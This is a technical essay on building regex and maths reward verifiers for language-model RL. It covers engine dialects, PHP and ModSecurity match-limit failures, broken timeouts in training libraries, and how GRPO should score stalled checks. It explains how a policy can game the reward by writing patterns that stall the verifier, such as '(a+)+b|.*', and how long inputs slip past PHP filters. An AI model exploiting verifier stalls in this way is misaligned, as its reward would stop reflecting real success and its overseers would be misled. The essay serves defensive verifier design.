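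When the policy writes the pattern, the verifier cannot rewrite it so easily. The easiest fix is to name the dialect in the prompt, for example "Write a pattern for RE2, which does not support lookaround or backreferences. `\d` matches only 0 to 9." It is then fair to score a pattern that uses lookaround as wrong. This is less suitable for training a model to write good Python regexes, because the policy would learn habits that Python does not require. It can also make some tasks unreasonably hard, such as matching strings that must contain eight given characters in any order.

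Before training, the developers screen the tasks by compiling every reference solution with the verifier's own engine and running it on the test strings. If a reference doesn't compile or gives the wrong result on any test string, they should rewrite or drop the task. This catches differences in how engines treat `$` and `\d` as well as missing features. A policy can still use lookahead where the reference didn't, so the prompt still needs to name the dialect.

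The remaining option is to try the linear-time engine first and send any pattern it refuses to a backtracking engine with a limit. This rejects the fewest correct answers, and there is little alternative for tasks that require backreferences. But it lets the policy choose the engine, because adding an empty lookahead, `(?=)`, to any pattern makes RE2 refuse it. The pattern `(?=)^(a+)+$` would go straight to the backtracking engine and could stall there. The same addition could also change the verdict on a test string if the two engines use different dialects.

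Fancy-regex avoids most of the dialect problem because it builds on Rust's regex crate and adds backtracking for the features the crate lacks. Since version 0.3.0, released in 2019, it has also limited backtracking and returned an error once a search exceeds the limit, according to its *Changelog*. Unlike a time limit, a step limit gives the same result on a slow machine as on a fast one. Some steps can take longer than others, though, so the verifier still needs to run the check in a process it can kill.

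If RE2's syntax is acceptable for a training run, the prompt and the screening are enough. The backtracking fallback makes sense when the policy is supposed to learn a dialect that includes backreferences and lookaround. The verifier should then use that dialect's own engine for every pattern, with a limit on each check. Splitting the patterns between two engines would save some time but bring back the differences in the table above.

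## PHP and web firewalls: when a match limit is read as "no match"

A backtracking engine with a match limit can find a match, establish that there is none, or reach the limit before doing either. When code allows for only the first two outcomes, programmers often end up counting the third as "no match". PHP, a language that runs many websites, and ModSecurity, a firewall for web servers, both had this problem long before anyone used regexes to score language models.

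### PHP's backtracking limit

PHP passes its regexes to PCRE, the backtracking library that Cox first considered for Code Search. A setting called `pcre.backtrack_limit` caps the work PCRE may do on one search. PHP's *Runtime Configuration* page gives the default as 1,000,000, up from 100,000 before version 5.3.7. In a bug report to PHP (2007), a user complained that the old limit made many quite simple regexes fail, and suggested PCRE's own default of 10,000,000.

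When a search reaches the limit, the function `preg_match` returns `false`. The manual page for PHP's *preg_match* lists the other return values as 1 for a match and 0 for no match. Whether a program can tell 0 from `false` depends on how it tests the result, here called `$r`:

| Outcome | `$r` | `if ($r)` | `$r == 0` | `$r === 0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | 1 | true | false | false |
| no match | 0 | false | true | true |
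| limit reached | `false` | false | true | false |

The loose comparison `==` converts both sides to the same type first, which makes `false` equal to 0. The strict comparison `===` also requires the types to agree. The manual page recommends `===`, but its first example uses a plain `if` and prints "A match was not found." for anything other than a match. This is harmless in the example because its pattern, the literal word "php", cannot backtrack much.

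Testing the result of `preg_match` with a plain `if` is unsafe in a filter for forbidden input. *Bad Meets evil* (2017), an article by a security researcher, discusses the pattern `<(?:\w+)\W+?[\w]`, which matches an opening HTML tag so that a site can stop visitors from inserting scripts into its pages. A long enough input makes `preg_match` return `false`, which a plain `if` treats as no match, so the filter lets the input through.

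Until November 2010, even a strict comparison could not detect that a match had exceeded the limit. The test script in PHP's *Docs say preg_match() returns FALSE on error, but it returns int(0)* (2010) sets the limit to 1 and runs a pattern that exceeds it. `preg_match` returned 0, as it does for a failed match, and only a separate function, `preg_last_error`, reported the error. Three months earlier, a report that PHP's developers first closed as "Bogus" had shown that PCRE returned an error code in such cases, so PHP was discarding it.

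The fix was to check PCRE's error code before returning the number of matches. Jamie, who sent the patch to the developers' mailing list, also had to correct a couple of PHP's own tests, which had relied on getting 0 after an error. The same confusion appears in an older edition of PHP's *preg_match* page, for versions 3 and 4, which documented `FALSE` for both "no match" and "an error occurred".

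In current PHP, `preg_match` still returns `false` for several different failures, including an invalid pattern, which also triggers a warning. PHP's *preg_last_error* page lists separate codes for the backtracking limit, the recursion limit and badly encoded text, among others.

One of these codes is for the stack limit of PCRE's just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates patterns into machine code and has been on by default since PHP 7. Contributors to the developers' mailing list discussed the pattern `^(foo)+$`, which fails on a long enough series of `foo`s. Reading that failure as "no match" would be wrong, because every such series matches the pattern.

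The JIT compiler also changes which searches fail. In a 2015 report to PHP, the same script printed eight 1s under PHP 5 and alternating 1s and 0s under PHP 7, with the limit at 1,000,000 in both. The script reduced every result to 1 or 0, so a 0 could mean either a failed match or an error. A step limit therefore gives consistent results only on machines with the same engine version and settings.

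### ModSecurity's match limits

ModSecurity checks each request to a web server against a list of rules, many of which use regexes that describe attacks. Through version 2.5.11, an attacker could tie up the firewall with a request that made one of these regexes backtrack. AusCERT's *New version of ModSecurity released* (2010), a February 16 bulletin from an Australian computer emergency team, reports that version 2.5.12 added limits on the number of calls to PCRE's matching function in a single search and on how deeply those calls can nest. The research team at Sogeti/ESEC discovered the problem, according to the developers' log, which Lieskovsky (2010) quoted for Red Hat in *ModSecurity*.

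ModSecurity's *Reference Manual* for version 2 gives a default of 1,500 for both limits, a small fraction of what PHP allows. In *re_operators.c* from version 2.9.1, a regex rule that reached either limit set a flag named `MSC_PCRE_LIMITS_EXCEEDED`, wrote "PCRE limits exceeded" to the log and returned 0, which a code comment labels "No match." An attack rule that reached a limit therefore had the same immediate effect as one that found nothing, and the firewall went on to the next rule.

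Other regex errors returned −1. The manual describes a setting for negative results, `SecInterceptOnError`, but it did not apply to the match-limit error, which returned 0. It would not have blocked the request anyway, because turning it on only makes ModSecurity skip the remaining rules in that phase of processing. When it is off, ModSecurity ignores the failed rule and continues.

Administrators had to use the flag, and ModSecurity's recommended configuration does this with rule 200005, which denies any request for which an internal error flag is set. One search over the limit is enough to block the whole request, whatever the other rules found.

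ModSecurity runs the rules within a phase in the order they appear in the configuration, so rule 200005 catches only the limits that earlier rules have hit. An administrator who loads more attack rules for the same phase after rule 200005 needs a second check at the end.

Blocking also makes a low limit more disruptive, because harmless requests can exceed it too. The recommended configuration originally set both limits to 1,000, and the Linux distribution Debian raised them to 100,000 in a December 2016 patch. Version 3 of the firewall had no such setting until 3.0.10. According to ModSecurity's *Reference Manual (v3.x)*, version 3 now has the match limit and the flag, but not the recursion limit.

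### Twenty strings and a pattern that accepts everything

A reward verifier can make the same mistake in any language. In Python, for example, a handler that catches a timeout and sets `matched = False` has the same effect as ModSecurity's `return 0`.

Suppose the task is to write a pattern that matches only strings without four *a*'s in a row. The verifier has ten positive strings, such as `banana`, and ten negative ones, each starting with forty *a*'s followed by a *c*. It matches the pattern against each whole string and gives one point for each correct classification. The policy outputs `(a+)+b|.*`.

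The second branch, `.*`, matches any line of text, so the pattern accepts all twenty strings. It classifies the ten positives correctly and the ten negatives incorrectly, so its true score is 10 out of 20, which is the score RE2 would produce.

A backtracking engine tries the branches in order. On `banana`, the first branch fails at the opening *b*, and `.*` then matches. On a negative string, `(a+)+` can split the forty *a*'s in 2^39 ways, or about 550 billion, and none of them leads to a *b*, so the engine hits its limit before it reaches `.*`. If the verifier treats this as "no match", it counts all ten negatives as correctly rejected and scores the pattern 20 out of 20.

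The policy could learn this trick by accident. If one output happened to combine a nested repetition with a catch-all branch, it would get full marks and a large positive advantage, and training would make similar patterns more likely.

Counting a stall as a match causes the same problem with positive strings. Suppose another task has positives that start with forty *a*'s and a *c*, and negatives that start with some other letter. The pattern `(a+)+b` matches none of the strings, so its true score is also 10 out of 20. But it stalls on every positive, so a verifier that counts stalls as matches would again award 20.

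Leaving the stalled strings out of the total doesn't work either. In the first example, the pattern is right about all ten remaining strings, so it scores 100%.

If a pattern classifies *c* strings correctly and stalls on *u* others, its true score is between *c* and *c* + *u*. For `(a+)+b|.*`, the range is 10 to 20, and the verifier cannot narrow it without finishing the searches. Each search should therefore return matched, not matched or undecided. If any result is undecided, the verifier should give no credit for any of the strings, because the true score is still unknown. Similarly, ModSecurity's rule 200005 denies a request when a search exceeds the match limit.

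```python
from enum import Enum

class Result(Enum):
    MATCHED = 1
    NOT_MATCHED = 2
    UNDECIDED = 3

    def __bool__(self):
        raise TypeError("compare results with 'is'")

def grade(search, positives, negatives):
    tests = [(s, Result.MATCHED) for s in positives]
    tests += [(s, Result.NOT_MATCHED) for s in negatives]
    correct = 0
    for text, expected in tests:
        result = search(text)
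        if result is Result.UNDECIDED:
            return Result.UNDECIDED    # no credit, so stop here
        if result is expected:
            correct += 1
    return correct
```

The `search` function runs the policy's pattern on one whole string, in a process that the verifier can kill. It returns `UNDECIDED` if the engine reports that it hit a limit or if the process runs out of time. The `__bool__` method prevents the kind of mistake that loose comparison allows in PHP. If a programmer writes `if search(text):`, the method raises an error immediately instead of letting the code give a wrong reward.

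### Does this throw away partial credit?

The obvious objection is that a nearly perfect answer can lose all credit because of one slow string. The earlier pattern for words separated by spaces, `(\w+\s?)+`, may classify nineteen strings correctly and stall on the last, a long word followed by an exclamation mark. It then gets no credit and scores below `.*`, which finishes every search and gets half of the strings right. If both patterns were in the same group of outputs, training would favour `.*`, even though it is the worse pattern.

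A milder rule would count each undecided string as wrong and keep the points for the rest. This gives the pattern 19 out of 20. The rule is safe in one respect, because the score is always *c*, which can never exceed the true score. Under the same rule, `(a+)+b|.*` would get 10.

But `.*` alone also gets 10. Under the milder rule, a stall doesn't lower the policy's score on a string it would have got wrong anyway, so training doesn't favor the fast pattern over the slow one. With a limit of five seconds per search, the slow pattern, `(a+)+b|.*`, takes at least 50 seconds to grade if the searches run one after another, while the strict rule lets the verifier stop after the first stall. The milder rule also gives 19 points for an unfinished check and 10 for a finished wrong answer, so a policy could score higher with patterns that stall than with patterns that don't.

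How much the strict rule reduces the reward depends on the rest of the verifier. If only patterns that classify all twenty strings correctly earn a reward, the rule makes no further difference, because one wrong string already forfeits everything. If the verifier gives partial credit, most of the lost credit is due to the backtracking engine, and switching to a linear-time engine recovers it without reopening the loophole. With a linear-time engine, `(\w+\s?)+` finishes on the long word, correctly rejects it and gets all 20 points.

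The objection is stronger when the task needs backreferences and the verifier has to backtrack. A busy machine can then make ordinary searches exceed a time limit, and under the strict rule a single timeout removes all credit. If each of twenty searches independently has a 1% chance of timing out this way, about 18% of answers lose all their credit. Developers can reduce this by setting the limit far above what their reference solutions need, or by repeating an undecided search once before denying the answer credit. A pattern that still stalls has a real defect, because it would also hang a program that used it on the same kind of string.

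### Undecided, invalid and unsupported

The three results apply only after the engine has accepted the pattern. A pattern such as `(a+`, which is missing a parenthesis, is invalid, and the verifier can score it as wrong without running a search. A valid pattern that the engine rejects, for example because it contains lookahead, is unsupported, and whether it counts as wrong depends on the dialect specified in the prompt. If compilation times out, the result is undecided because it is still unknown whether the engine would accept the pattern.

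A verifier that logs these outcomes separately is easier to repair. A rise in invalid patterns means that the policy is writing bad syntax, while a rise in unsupported ones suggests that the prompt doesn't describe the dialect clearly enough. Many undecided results point to the engine or its limits. If PHP returns its error code for badly encoded text and the developers supplied the test strings, the error is in their data, and the policy should not lose reward for it.

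## verl and Math-Verify: timeouts that did not fire

A rule for undecided checks is useful only if something ends a stalled check. Several open-source training libraries had time limits that could not take effect. The clearest case is verl, ByteDance's reinforcement learning library for language models, which uses Math-Verify to grade mathematical answers.

Math-Verify is a Python library from Hugging Face that checks whether two answers are equal, for example 2*x* + 6 and 2(*x* + 3). It extracts the answer from the model's text and compares the two expressions symbolically. Either step can take extremely long on an odd input, so Math-Verify has the operating system send the program a signal, SIGALRM, after a few seconds. Math-Verify's handler for that signal raises an exception, which ends the check.

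Python lets only a program's main thread install such a handler. In any other thread, the attempt raises a `ValueError`. verl called Math-Verify from worker threads, so the check failed before comparing anything.

The failure was easy to miss because verl's scoring function caught every exception and returned its starting value, 0.0. In a December 31 pull request, yyDing1 (2025) cited a user's report titled "math_verify reward return 0 when using async". If every answer in a GRPO group scores 0, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

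yyDing1 proposed a reward manager that sends checks to separate processes, each with its own main thread, where the alarm works. Ding (2026), in *Reward Loop*, lists it among verl's built-in managers under the name `remote` and recommends it for Math-Verify, but developers have to select it.

Pull request 5635 later stopped the crash by setting both of Math-Verify's time limits to `None`. Math-Verify then no longer installed an alarm handler, which avoided the `ValueError` but left its running time unlimited. The function still had a `timeout_score` argument and a branch for timeouts, although Math-Verify could no longer raise one. MaxwellJryao, in *[reward] fix*, the follow-up, reports that reward workers could now hang indefinitely on some outputs.

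TRL's developers made a similar trade in pull request 5281 to the Hugging Face training library. According to TRL's documentation, the `accuracy_reward` function turns off the alarm-based limits when it runs outside the main thread. The same reward function can therefore have a time limit in one training program and none in another.

### Moving the check into a subprocess

MaxwellJryao's change, pull request 5839, restored the limit in verl as follows:

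1. verl submits the output and the reference answer to a pool of four worker processes.
2. Math-Verify runs in the worker's main thread with its alarms on.
3. The thread that submitted the check waits up to 30 seconds for the result. If none arrives, it returns `timeout_score`, which is 0 by default.

MaxwellJryao tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO on a four-machine cluster. An automated reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, then pointed out a risk in how the pool started its workers. By default, Python on Linux used fork, which copies the running program. If another thread holds a lock at that moment, the copy inherits the lock but not the thread that would release it, so the copy may wait forever. The reviewer suggested spawn, which starts a fresh Python process.

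verl's developers merged the change, and the merged code uses spawn. It also prints unexpected exceptions instead of discarding them, but it still returns 0.0 afterwards. If Math-Verify is missing on one machine, every answer checked there scores 0, and only the log shows why.

### A wait that leaves the worker running

The 30-second limit comes from `future.result(timeout=30)`, which sets how long the caller waits but does not stop the worker. Math-Verify's own alarm usually stops the worker, but Python can run the alarm's handler only when the interpreter regains control. A calculation inside a C library that never checks for signals will therefore continue after the caller has stopped waiting.

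Each such calculation occupies one of the four workers. Once all four are busy, every new check waits in the queue for 30 seconds and scores 0, even if the answer is correct. The clock starts when verl submits the check, so time in the queue counts against the limit. Expired checks stay in the queue, so a worker that recovers will first work through checks that have already scored 0.

MindSpeed RL, a training library for Huawei's Ascend processors, is more exposed to this problem. The main accuracy check in its rule-based verifier uses a shared pool of 16 processes and waits one second for each result. The check turns off the comparison function's own timeout, so nothing inside the worker interrupts a stalled comparison.

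Suppose one output in 10,000 stalls permanently and each training step has 4,096 outputs. On average, the sixteenth stall comes after 160,000 outputs, or about 39 steps. From then on, every answer scores 0.0, which is higher than this verifier's score for a wrong answer. The verifier also submits answers one at a time, so each step spends 68 minutes waiting for results that never come.

The pool's recovery mechanism would not clear stalled workers. The comments describe a periodic reset, and the code sets the threshold at 100,000 tasks, but nothing increases the task counter, so the reset never runs. The code also rebuilds the pool if submitting a task raises an error, but a pool full of stalled workers still accepts tasks. Even a rebuild would leave the old workers running, because it calls `shutdown(wait=False)`, which does not kill them.

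Two of MindSpeed RL's other accuracy checks run a regex in the main process without any limit. After the opening reasoning tag, the pattern requires a closing reasoning tag, `<answer>`, `\boxed{`, a closing brace and `</answer>`, in that order, with `.*` before each. A model stuck in a loop could repeat the first four items a hundred times and never write `</answer>`. The text would be only about 2,400 characters long, but the regex engine would try about 4.4 million ways to match the four items, searching the rest of the text for the missing tag each time.

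Developers can avoid exhausting the pool by killing and replacing any worker that overruns. inclusionAI, which develops the training library AReaL, fixed a bug it described as "math verifier blocks the async training" by replacing Python's standard process pool in AReaL's math verifier with `ProcessPool` from the pebble library. If a task exceeds a time limit set for it, pebble kills the process and starts another.

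A verifier should also report when it runs out of time or capacity. OpenEnv's *QED Math Environment*, a Hugging Face training environment, runs Math-Verify in two to eight worker processes and waits up to five seconds for each result. It limits the queue to 32 requests per worker, retries once after an infrastructure failure, and can restart its workers. It counts timeouts separately from wrong answers and reports the queue length and the number of restarts. Its documentation includes a load test to run before deployment, which sends 2,000 requests, 64 at a time, and allows at most 5% to time out.

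Even when the limit works, a few slow checks can delay a whole training run. In *DistRS*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a policy wrote GPU programs. Training could not continue until all 2,048 outputs in a batch had rewards. Most checks that ran took similar amounts of time, but a few took much longer.

In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues explain that reacting to a timeout is too late because, by the time it fires, other requests have been waiting behind the slow one. Their reward service, DistRS, therefore estimates the longest possible delay while requests are still in the queue, using the timeout as the upper limit for a slow check. It adds workers if the batch could finish late. In one training setup, this added 0.62 seconds per batch on average and used 3.79 times less GPU time than the baseline.

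### verl's guard against catastrophic backtracking

verl later gained a limit whose comment names the problem directly. The `NaiveRewardManager` class scores outputs one after another in the program that controls training. verl's version 0.5 had no time limit there. In the newer code, verl's developers warn that a long, degenerate output can trigger "catastrophic regex backtracking" and block the whole training loop.

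The new option, `compute_score_timeout`, sets a limit in seconds for each output. It is off by default. If it is on and a check exceeds the limit, verl prints a message, assigns a reward of 0.0 and moves on to the next output.

The guard uses the same kind of alarm as Math-Verify, so it also works only in the main thread. In any other thread, the code catches the resulting `ValueError` and runs the check with no time limit. It doesn't log a warning, so a developer who has set a five-second limit can't tell from the log that the limit isn't being applied.

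The alarm can also fail on the main thread. A Unix process has only one timer of this kind, so a reward function that sets its own alarm, as Math-Verify does, replaces the guard's. The guard's timer also fires only once, so a reward function that accidentally catches the timeout exception could then run indefinitely. This might happen in a function that tries several extraction patterns in turn and catches any exception before moving to the next one.

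Most new training runs probably do not use this guard. Ding describes the distributed Reward Loop as verl's default way to compute rewards. The Reward Loop has its own managers, and MaxwellJryao reports that its workers call scoring functions from a thread pool.

### Interrupting Python's `re`

A signal can interrupt a search in Python's built-in `re` module, but only if the search is running in the main thread. Participants in the Python forum discussion *Add an opt-in timeout parameter to re to mitigate catastrophic backtracking* explained that when a signal arrives, Python only sets a flag, and the handler runs when some code checks that flag. The regex engine, which is written in C, checks this flag during a search, so pressing Ctrl+C on Linux can stop a runaway search.

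A stalled search is much harder to stop in a worker thread. Standard Python's global interpreter lock (GIL) lets only one thread run Python code at a time. A regex search holds the lock from start to finish, so every other thread in the process has to wait, including the main thread, which would have to run the signal handler, and any thread timing the search.

This affects the two-level time limit in an earlier version of Verifiers, Prime Intellect's library of training environments. According to the Verifiers documentation, the `MathRubric` class runs Math-Verify in up to 50 threads. A check that takes longer than five seconds scores 0.0 and leaves only a debug message. Exceeding a hard limit of 120 seconds also logs a warning.

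The five-second and 120-second limits can both work for a slow symbolic comparison written in Python, because the interpreter regularly switches between threads. The comparison still occupies its thread after a timeout, as a slow compiler does in vLLM. If a regex search stalls, the code that enforces the limits cannot run until the search ends, so neither limit takes effect on time.

A later feature limits the time for a policy's whole attempt at a task. Verifiers labels an attempt that runs out of time `timed_out`, according to Prime Intellect's *Verifiers v0.1.13.dev8 Release Notes* (2026). This limit relies on Python's `asyncio.wait_for`, which also cannot act while a regex search holds the lock. For some tasks that run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, Verifiers also limits the sandbox's lifetime to the time allowed for the attempt plus an hour for scoring, up to 24 hours. The sandbox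 limit can end a stalled program even when Python inside the sandbox no longer responds.

### The debate over adding a timeout to `re`

Python's developers had already considered a built-in regex timeout. jblangston (2022) reported that a regex in an automated import job had held up the process "for many hours before someone noticed", and suggested a time limit. Tim Peters, a longtime Python developer, closed the request. He argued that "nobody would use it until after it was too late", but said the idea could be reconsidered if it gained support on a discussion list (Peters, 2022).

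The forum proposal responded to that invitation. Its author, who works at the software company Arbisoft, had seen single inputs freeze entire production servers. The proposed `timeout` argument would raise an `re.TimeoutError`, so programs could distinguish a timeout from a failed match. It would be off by default and add almost no overhead when unused. The third-party `regex` library already offers a timeout, but the author said many teams cannot add a dependency written in C. A subprocess with a kill timer also works, but seemed like a lot of extra code for one call to a standard function.

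Opponents repeated Peters's point that people who know about the danger can install `regex`, while people who don't will never set the option. They also worried about maintaining fragile code that others would treat as a security feature. Several argued that a regex is code, so a program should not run one from a stranger.

This last argument does not cover a fixed pattern that runs on untrusted text, which is the usual case in a reward verifier. One participant's example was `^#(_|[0-9]+)+#$`, a plausible pattern for invoice numbers. It took 69 seconds to fail on a string with a `#`, about thirty digits and a final `q`.

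Some participants preferred a limit on by default, perhaps ten seconds or a fixed number of steps. This would protect people who have never heard of catastrophic backtracking, but it could break programs that run long searches on purpose. Others doubted that Python's developers could agree on a number. `re` already has a step counter and a function that makes a search fail after a given count, but only in debugging builds of Python.

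The case for a built-in timeout is stronger for reward verifiers than for most programs, because verifier developers know that the text is untrusted and many already use `re`. But a timeout on each search would not limit the symbolic comparison, and, like .NET's, it would restart with every search.

### What makes a limit hold

Killing a separate process from outside is reliable because, on Unix systems, the kill signal does not depend on the GIL, on a handler or on the C library's cooperation. The following code for Linux runs a check this way, using the `Result` values defined for the earlier `grade` function:

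```python
import multiprocessing as mp
import resource

def child(sender, check, args):
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_CPU, (10, 10))        # seconds
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_AS, (4 * 2**30,) * 2) # 4 GiB
    sender.send(check(*args))

def run_limited(check, args, wall_seconds=60):
    ctx = mp.get_context("spawn")
    receiver, sender = ctx.Pipe(duplex=False)
    process = ctx.Process(target=child, args=(sender, check, args))
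    process.start()
    sender.close()
    try:
        if receiver.poll(wall_seconds):
            return receiver.recv()
        return Result.UNDECIDED          # still running
    except EOFError:
        return Result.UNDECIDED          # died without a result
    finally:
        process.kill()
        process.join()
        receiver.close()
```

The code sets two time limits because they catch different stalls. CPU time counts only the time a processor spends on the check, while wall-clock time also includes waiting. If 64 checks share 16 processor cores and each needs two seconds of CPU time, they take about eight seconds of wall-clock time. A five-second wall-clock limit would stop them all, although none has stalled. A CPU limit gives more consistent results on a busy machine, but it would never stop a process waiting for a lock, as in the fork problem above, because waiting uses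 no CPU time. The wall-clock limit catches that case and can be long.

The memory cap covers checks whose memory use keeps growing, such as one that expands an algebraic expression into millions of terms. Without a cap, one such check could use up the machine's memory, and the operating system might kill the training program instead of the check. In the forum discussion, a participant who had handled both untrusted patterns and untrusted text described a similar setup, with a dedicated worker and resource limits enforced through cgroups, a Linux feature that limits a group of processes together. A verifier that runs programs written by the policy needs this kind of group control because `process.kill()` does not stop other processes the check has started.

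If the regex engine supports a step limit, as fancy-regex does, the verifier can add one inside the process, so that the engine returns an error when a search exceeds it. In another post from *Add an opt-in timeout parameter to re to mitigate catastrophic backtracking*, a participant searched a file for `#(_|[0-9]+)+$` with the command-line tool ripgrep, using its backtracking engine, PCRE2, and got the error "match limit exceeded". A step limit covers only the regex search, so the rest of the check still needs the outer limits.

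Starting a new process for every check is slow, especially if each process has to load a large mathematics library, and the loading time counts toward both time limits. A busy verifier can keep a pool of processes running and replace only those that exceed a limit. It should start the clock when a worker begins the check, so that time in the queue cannot make a correct answer time out. Developers can test the limits by giving every worker a check that never finishes, queuing at least one more such check, and then submitting a correct answer. If the limits work, the correct answer still receives full marks.

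## What reward a timeout should receive

When a check times out, the verifier still has to return a reward for that output. Most libraries return zero. Whether zero is safe depends on the other outputs' rewards, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards for the same prompt.

### How GRPO compares outputs

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes GRPO as a variant of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, that uses memory more economically. The exact formula for an output's advantage is:

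advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. An advantage of zero has no direct effect on an output's likelihood.

Suppose two of eight outputs in a group are correct, five are wrong and one stalls the verifier. If correct answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73. The other six, including the stall, get −0.58. The table compares this with three other ways to score the same group.

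| Rewards | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Advantage if stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct 1, wrong 0, stall 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| correct 1, wrong 0, stall masked | 1.58 | −0.63 | 0 |
| correct 1, wrong −1, stall 0 | 1.60 | −0.73 | +0.44 |
| correct 1, wrong 0, stall −1 | 1.46 | −0.21 | −1.88 |

In the second row, the trainer leaves the stalled output out of the calculation, so training makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't push the stalled output in either direction. The third row is the dangerous one because wrong answers pull the group's mean down to −0.375, which puts a stall scored at 0 above average. Training then makes the stalled output more likely, even though the verifier never confirmed that it was correct.

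(Exact values vary a little between libraries. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the source code of TRL's GRPO trainer, divides by the sample standard deviation plus 0.0001, which makes the advantages in a group of eight about 6% smaller.)

### Why a stall must not beat a wrong answer

The effect is larger on a hard prompt. Suppose seven outputs are wrong and score −1, and the eighth stalls and scores 0. The mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the stall gets an advantage of +2.65. A correct eighth output would have got the same advantage, so training reinforces the stall as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct solution in the group.

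Narrowing the gap between the two scores does not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks with the gap. A stall that scores only 0.01 more than seven equally wrong answers still gets an advantage of about +2.65. In a group of *G* outputs, a lone higher score gets √(*G* − 1), which is 3.87 for a group of sixteen. In GRPO variants that skip the division, the stall's advantage shrinks with the gap, to about 0.009 for a gap of 0.01, but it stays positive.

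Let *s* be the reward for a stall and *w* the lowest reward a finished answer can get.

- If *s* is greater than *w*, a group with one stall and otherwise only answers at *w* gives the stall a positive advantage.
- If *s* is at most *w*, no output in any group scores below the stall. The mean is then at least *s*, so the stall's advantage can never be positive.

A stall must therefore score no higher than the worst finished answer, with or without the division.

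The rule applies to the total reward, which can be lower than the score for a wrong answer. For example, TRL includes a length penalty that falls from 0 to −1 as an output approaches its maximum length. If the correctness score is 1 or 0, a wrong answer at the maximum length receives a total of −1. TRL computes the penalty in a separate function, so it still applies when the correctness check stalls. But if a verifier computes both parts in one function, a timeout that replaces the result with 0 also removes the length penalty.

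### How existing libraries score timeouts

verl's `NaiveRewardManager` gives 0.0 to any check that it stops for exceeding the time limit, whatever range of scores the scoring function uses. This is safe with the function for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, because 0 is also that function's lowest score. According to verl's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset*, the function gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for the wrong format.

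It would not be safe with a function that gives −1 for wrong answers. verl also has a scoring function for DAPO, a later variant of GRPO whose published recipe uses 1 and −1, and NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* adapts that function for another training library. Developers who use a scorer of this kind should check its lowest value before they turn on verl's time limit. (NVIDIA's version does at least find the last boxed answer without a regex, by searching backward for `\boxed{` and counting braces, so that step cannot backtrack.)

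If correctness is the only reward, changing the score for wrong answers from −1 to 0 only stops timeouts from scoring higher than wrong answers. In groups without a timeout, every GRPO advantage stays the same, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. MindSpeed RL also scores timeouts above wrong answers and could make the same change.

Verifiers already satisfies the rule. Its maths scorer gives 0.0 to timeouts, wrong answers and answers it cannot parse.

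TRL has a feature that resembles masking. According to TRL's *grpo trainer*, a reward function can return `None` for a sample it does not apply to, and the trainer then sums only the values from the other reward functions. TRL's own `accuracy_reward` returns `None` when it cannot parse the reference answer. This is harmless because all outputs for a prompt share the same reference, so if correctness is the only reward, they all get the same value and an advantage of zero.

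If a developer returns `None` for a stalled check too, Hugging Face's code by default treats the missing value as zero when it adds up the rewards. If no other reward function scores the sample, its total is 0.0, and it still counts toward the group's mean, though the developer may expect the trainer to skip it. With wrong answers at −1, `None` therefore produces the +0.44 in the table. The `normalize_then_sum` setting rescales each function's scores before adding them and then counts a missing one as 0, which is the rescaled score of an average output, so the stall still ranks above a wrong answer.

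In Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two models for writing software, a series of checks determines each run's reward. The first check that fails sets the score:

1. A malformed tool call scores −0.1.
2. Quitting before a minimum number of tool calls also scores −0.1.
3. Running out of time or steps scores 0.0.
4. If the run passes all these checks, it scores 1.0 if the task's tests succeed and 0.0 if they fail.

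A timeout thus receives the same reward as a failed test and a higher one than quitting early. This has little effect because Poolside's algorithm compares each run's reward with the average of the others, weighted by length, and does not divide by the standard deviation. If seven runs quit early and the eighth runs out of time, the eighth gets an advantage of 0 − (−0.1) = +0.1. A successful run in its place would get +1.1. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, would give either run +2.65.

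Poolside ranked the runs this way because the penalty for quitting early is meant to stop the policy from giving up before it has checked its solution, and a policy that works until time runs out has not given up. This reasoning doesn't apply when the policy has finished its answer and the answer stalls the verifier.

### Does masking work better?

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding model trained with two time limits that have different consequences. If the policy's code does not pass the tests within five minutes, it scores 0, the same as for a failed test. If the policy is still working on its attempt after 20 minutes, or reaches the maximum number of steps or the maximum text length, training masks the attempt.

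The developers argue that masking keeps training from reinforcing aimless editing, since a policy can make a correct repair by chance and then edit unrelated files until time runs out. In a comparison on a model with 14 billion parameters, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. They also found that with masking, the policy wrote less at each step and took more steps. The final model, which combined masking with several other changes to GRPO, solved 42% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, up from 23% before training.

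The first reason is an argument against rewarding unfinished attempts. A score of 0 would also avoid rewarding them, so this is not a reason to prefer masking over a score of 0.

*ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from training a 4-billion-parameter model to repair scientific software, with limits on how many turns it could take and how much it could write. Without masking, the mean reward rose from 0.339 to 0.573 and then collapsed to 0.078, while the average turn shrank from 1,125 tokens to 327. With masking, the reward rose from 0.487 to 0.914 and turn length stayed about the same. The two runs started from different rewards, so masking may not explain the whole difference. Still, the shrinking turns suggest that the run without masking collapsed because the policy learned to write less, which is one way to avoid a negative advantage that applies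 to everything in a long attempt, including the useful parts.

Geng and colleagues still counted the masked attempts' rewards toward the group's average, but they did not update the model on the text of those attempts.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a disadvantage of leaving such attempts out. Attempts often became too long because the policy was repeating itself in a loop, and discarding them removed the examples that would have taught it to stop. The loops could then become more common during training. Geng and colleagues did not see such an increase. In one of their masked runs, the share of attempts that hit a limit fell from 39.5% to 6.6%.

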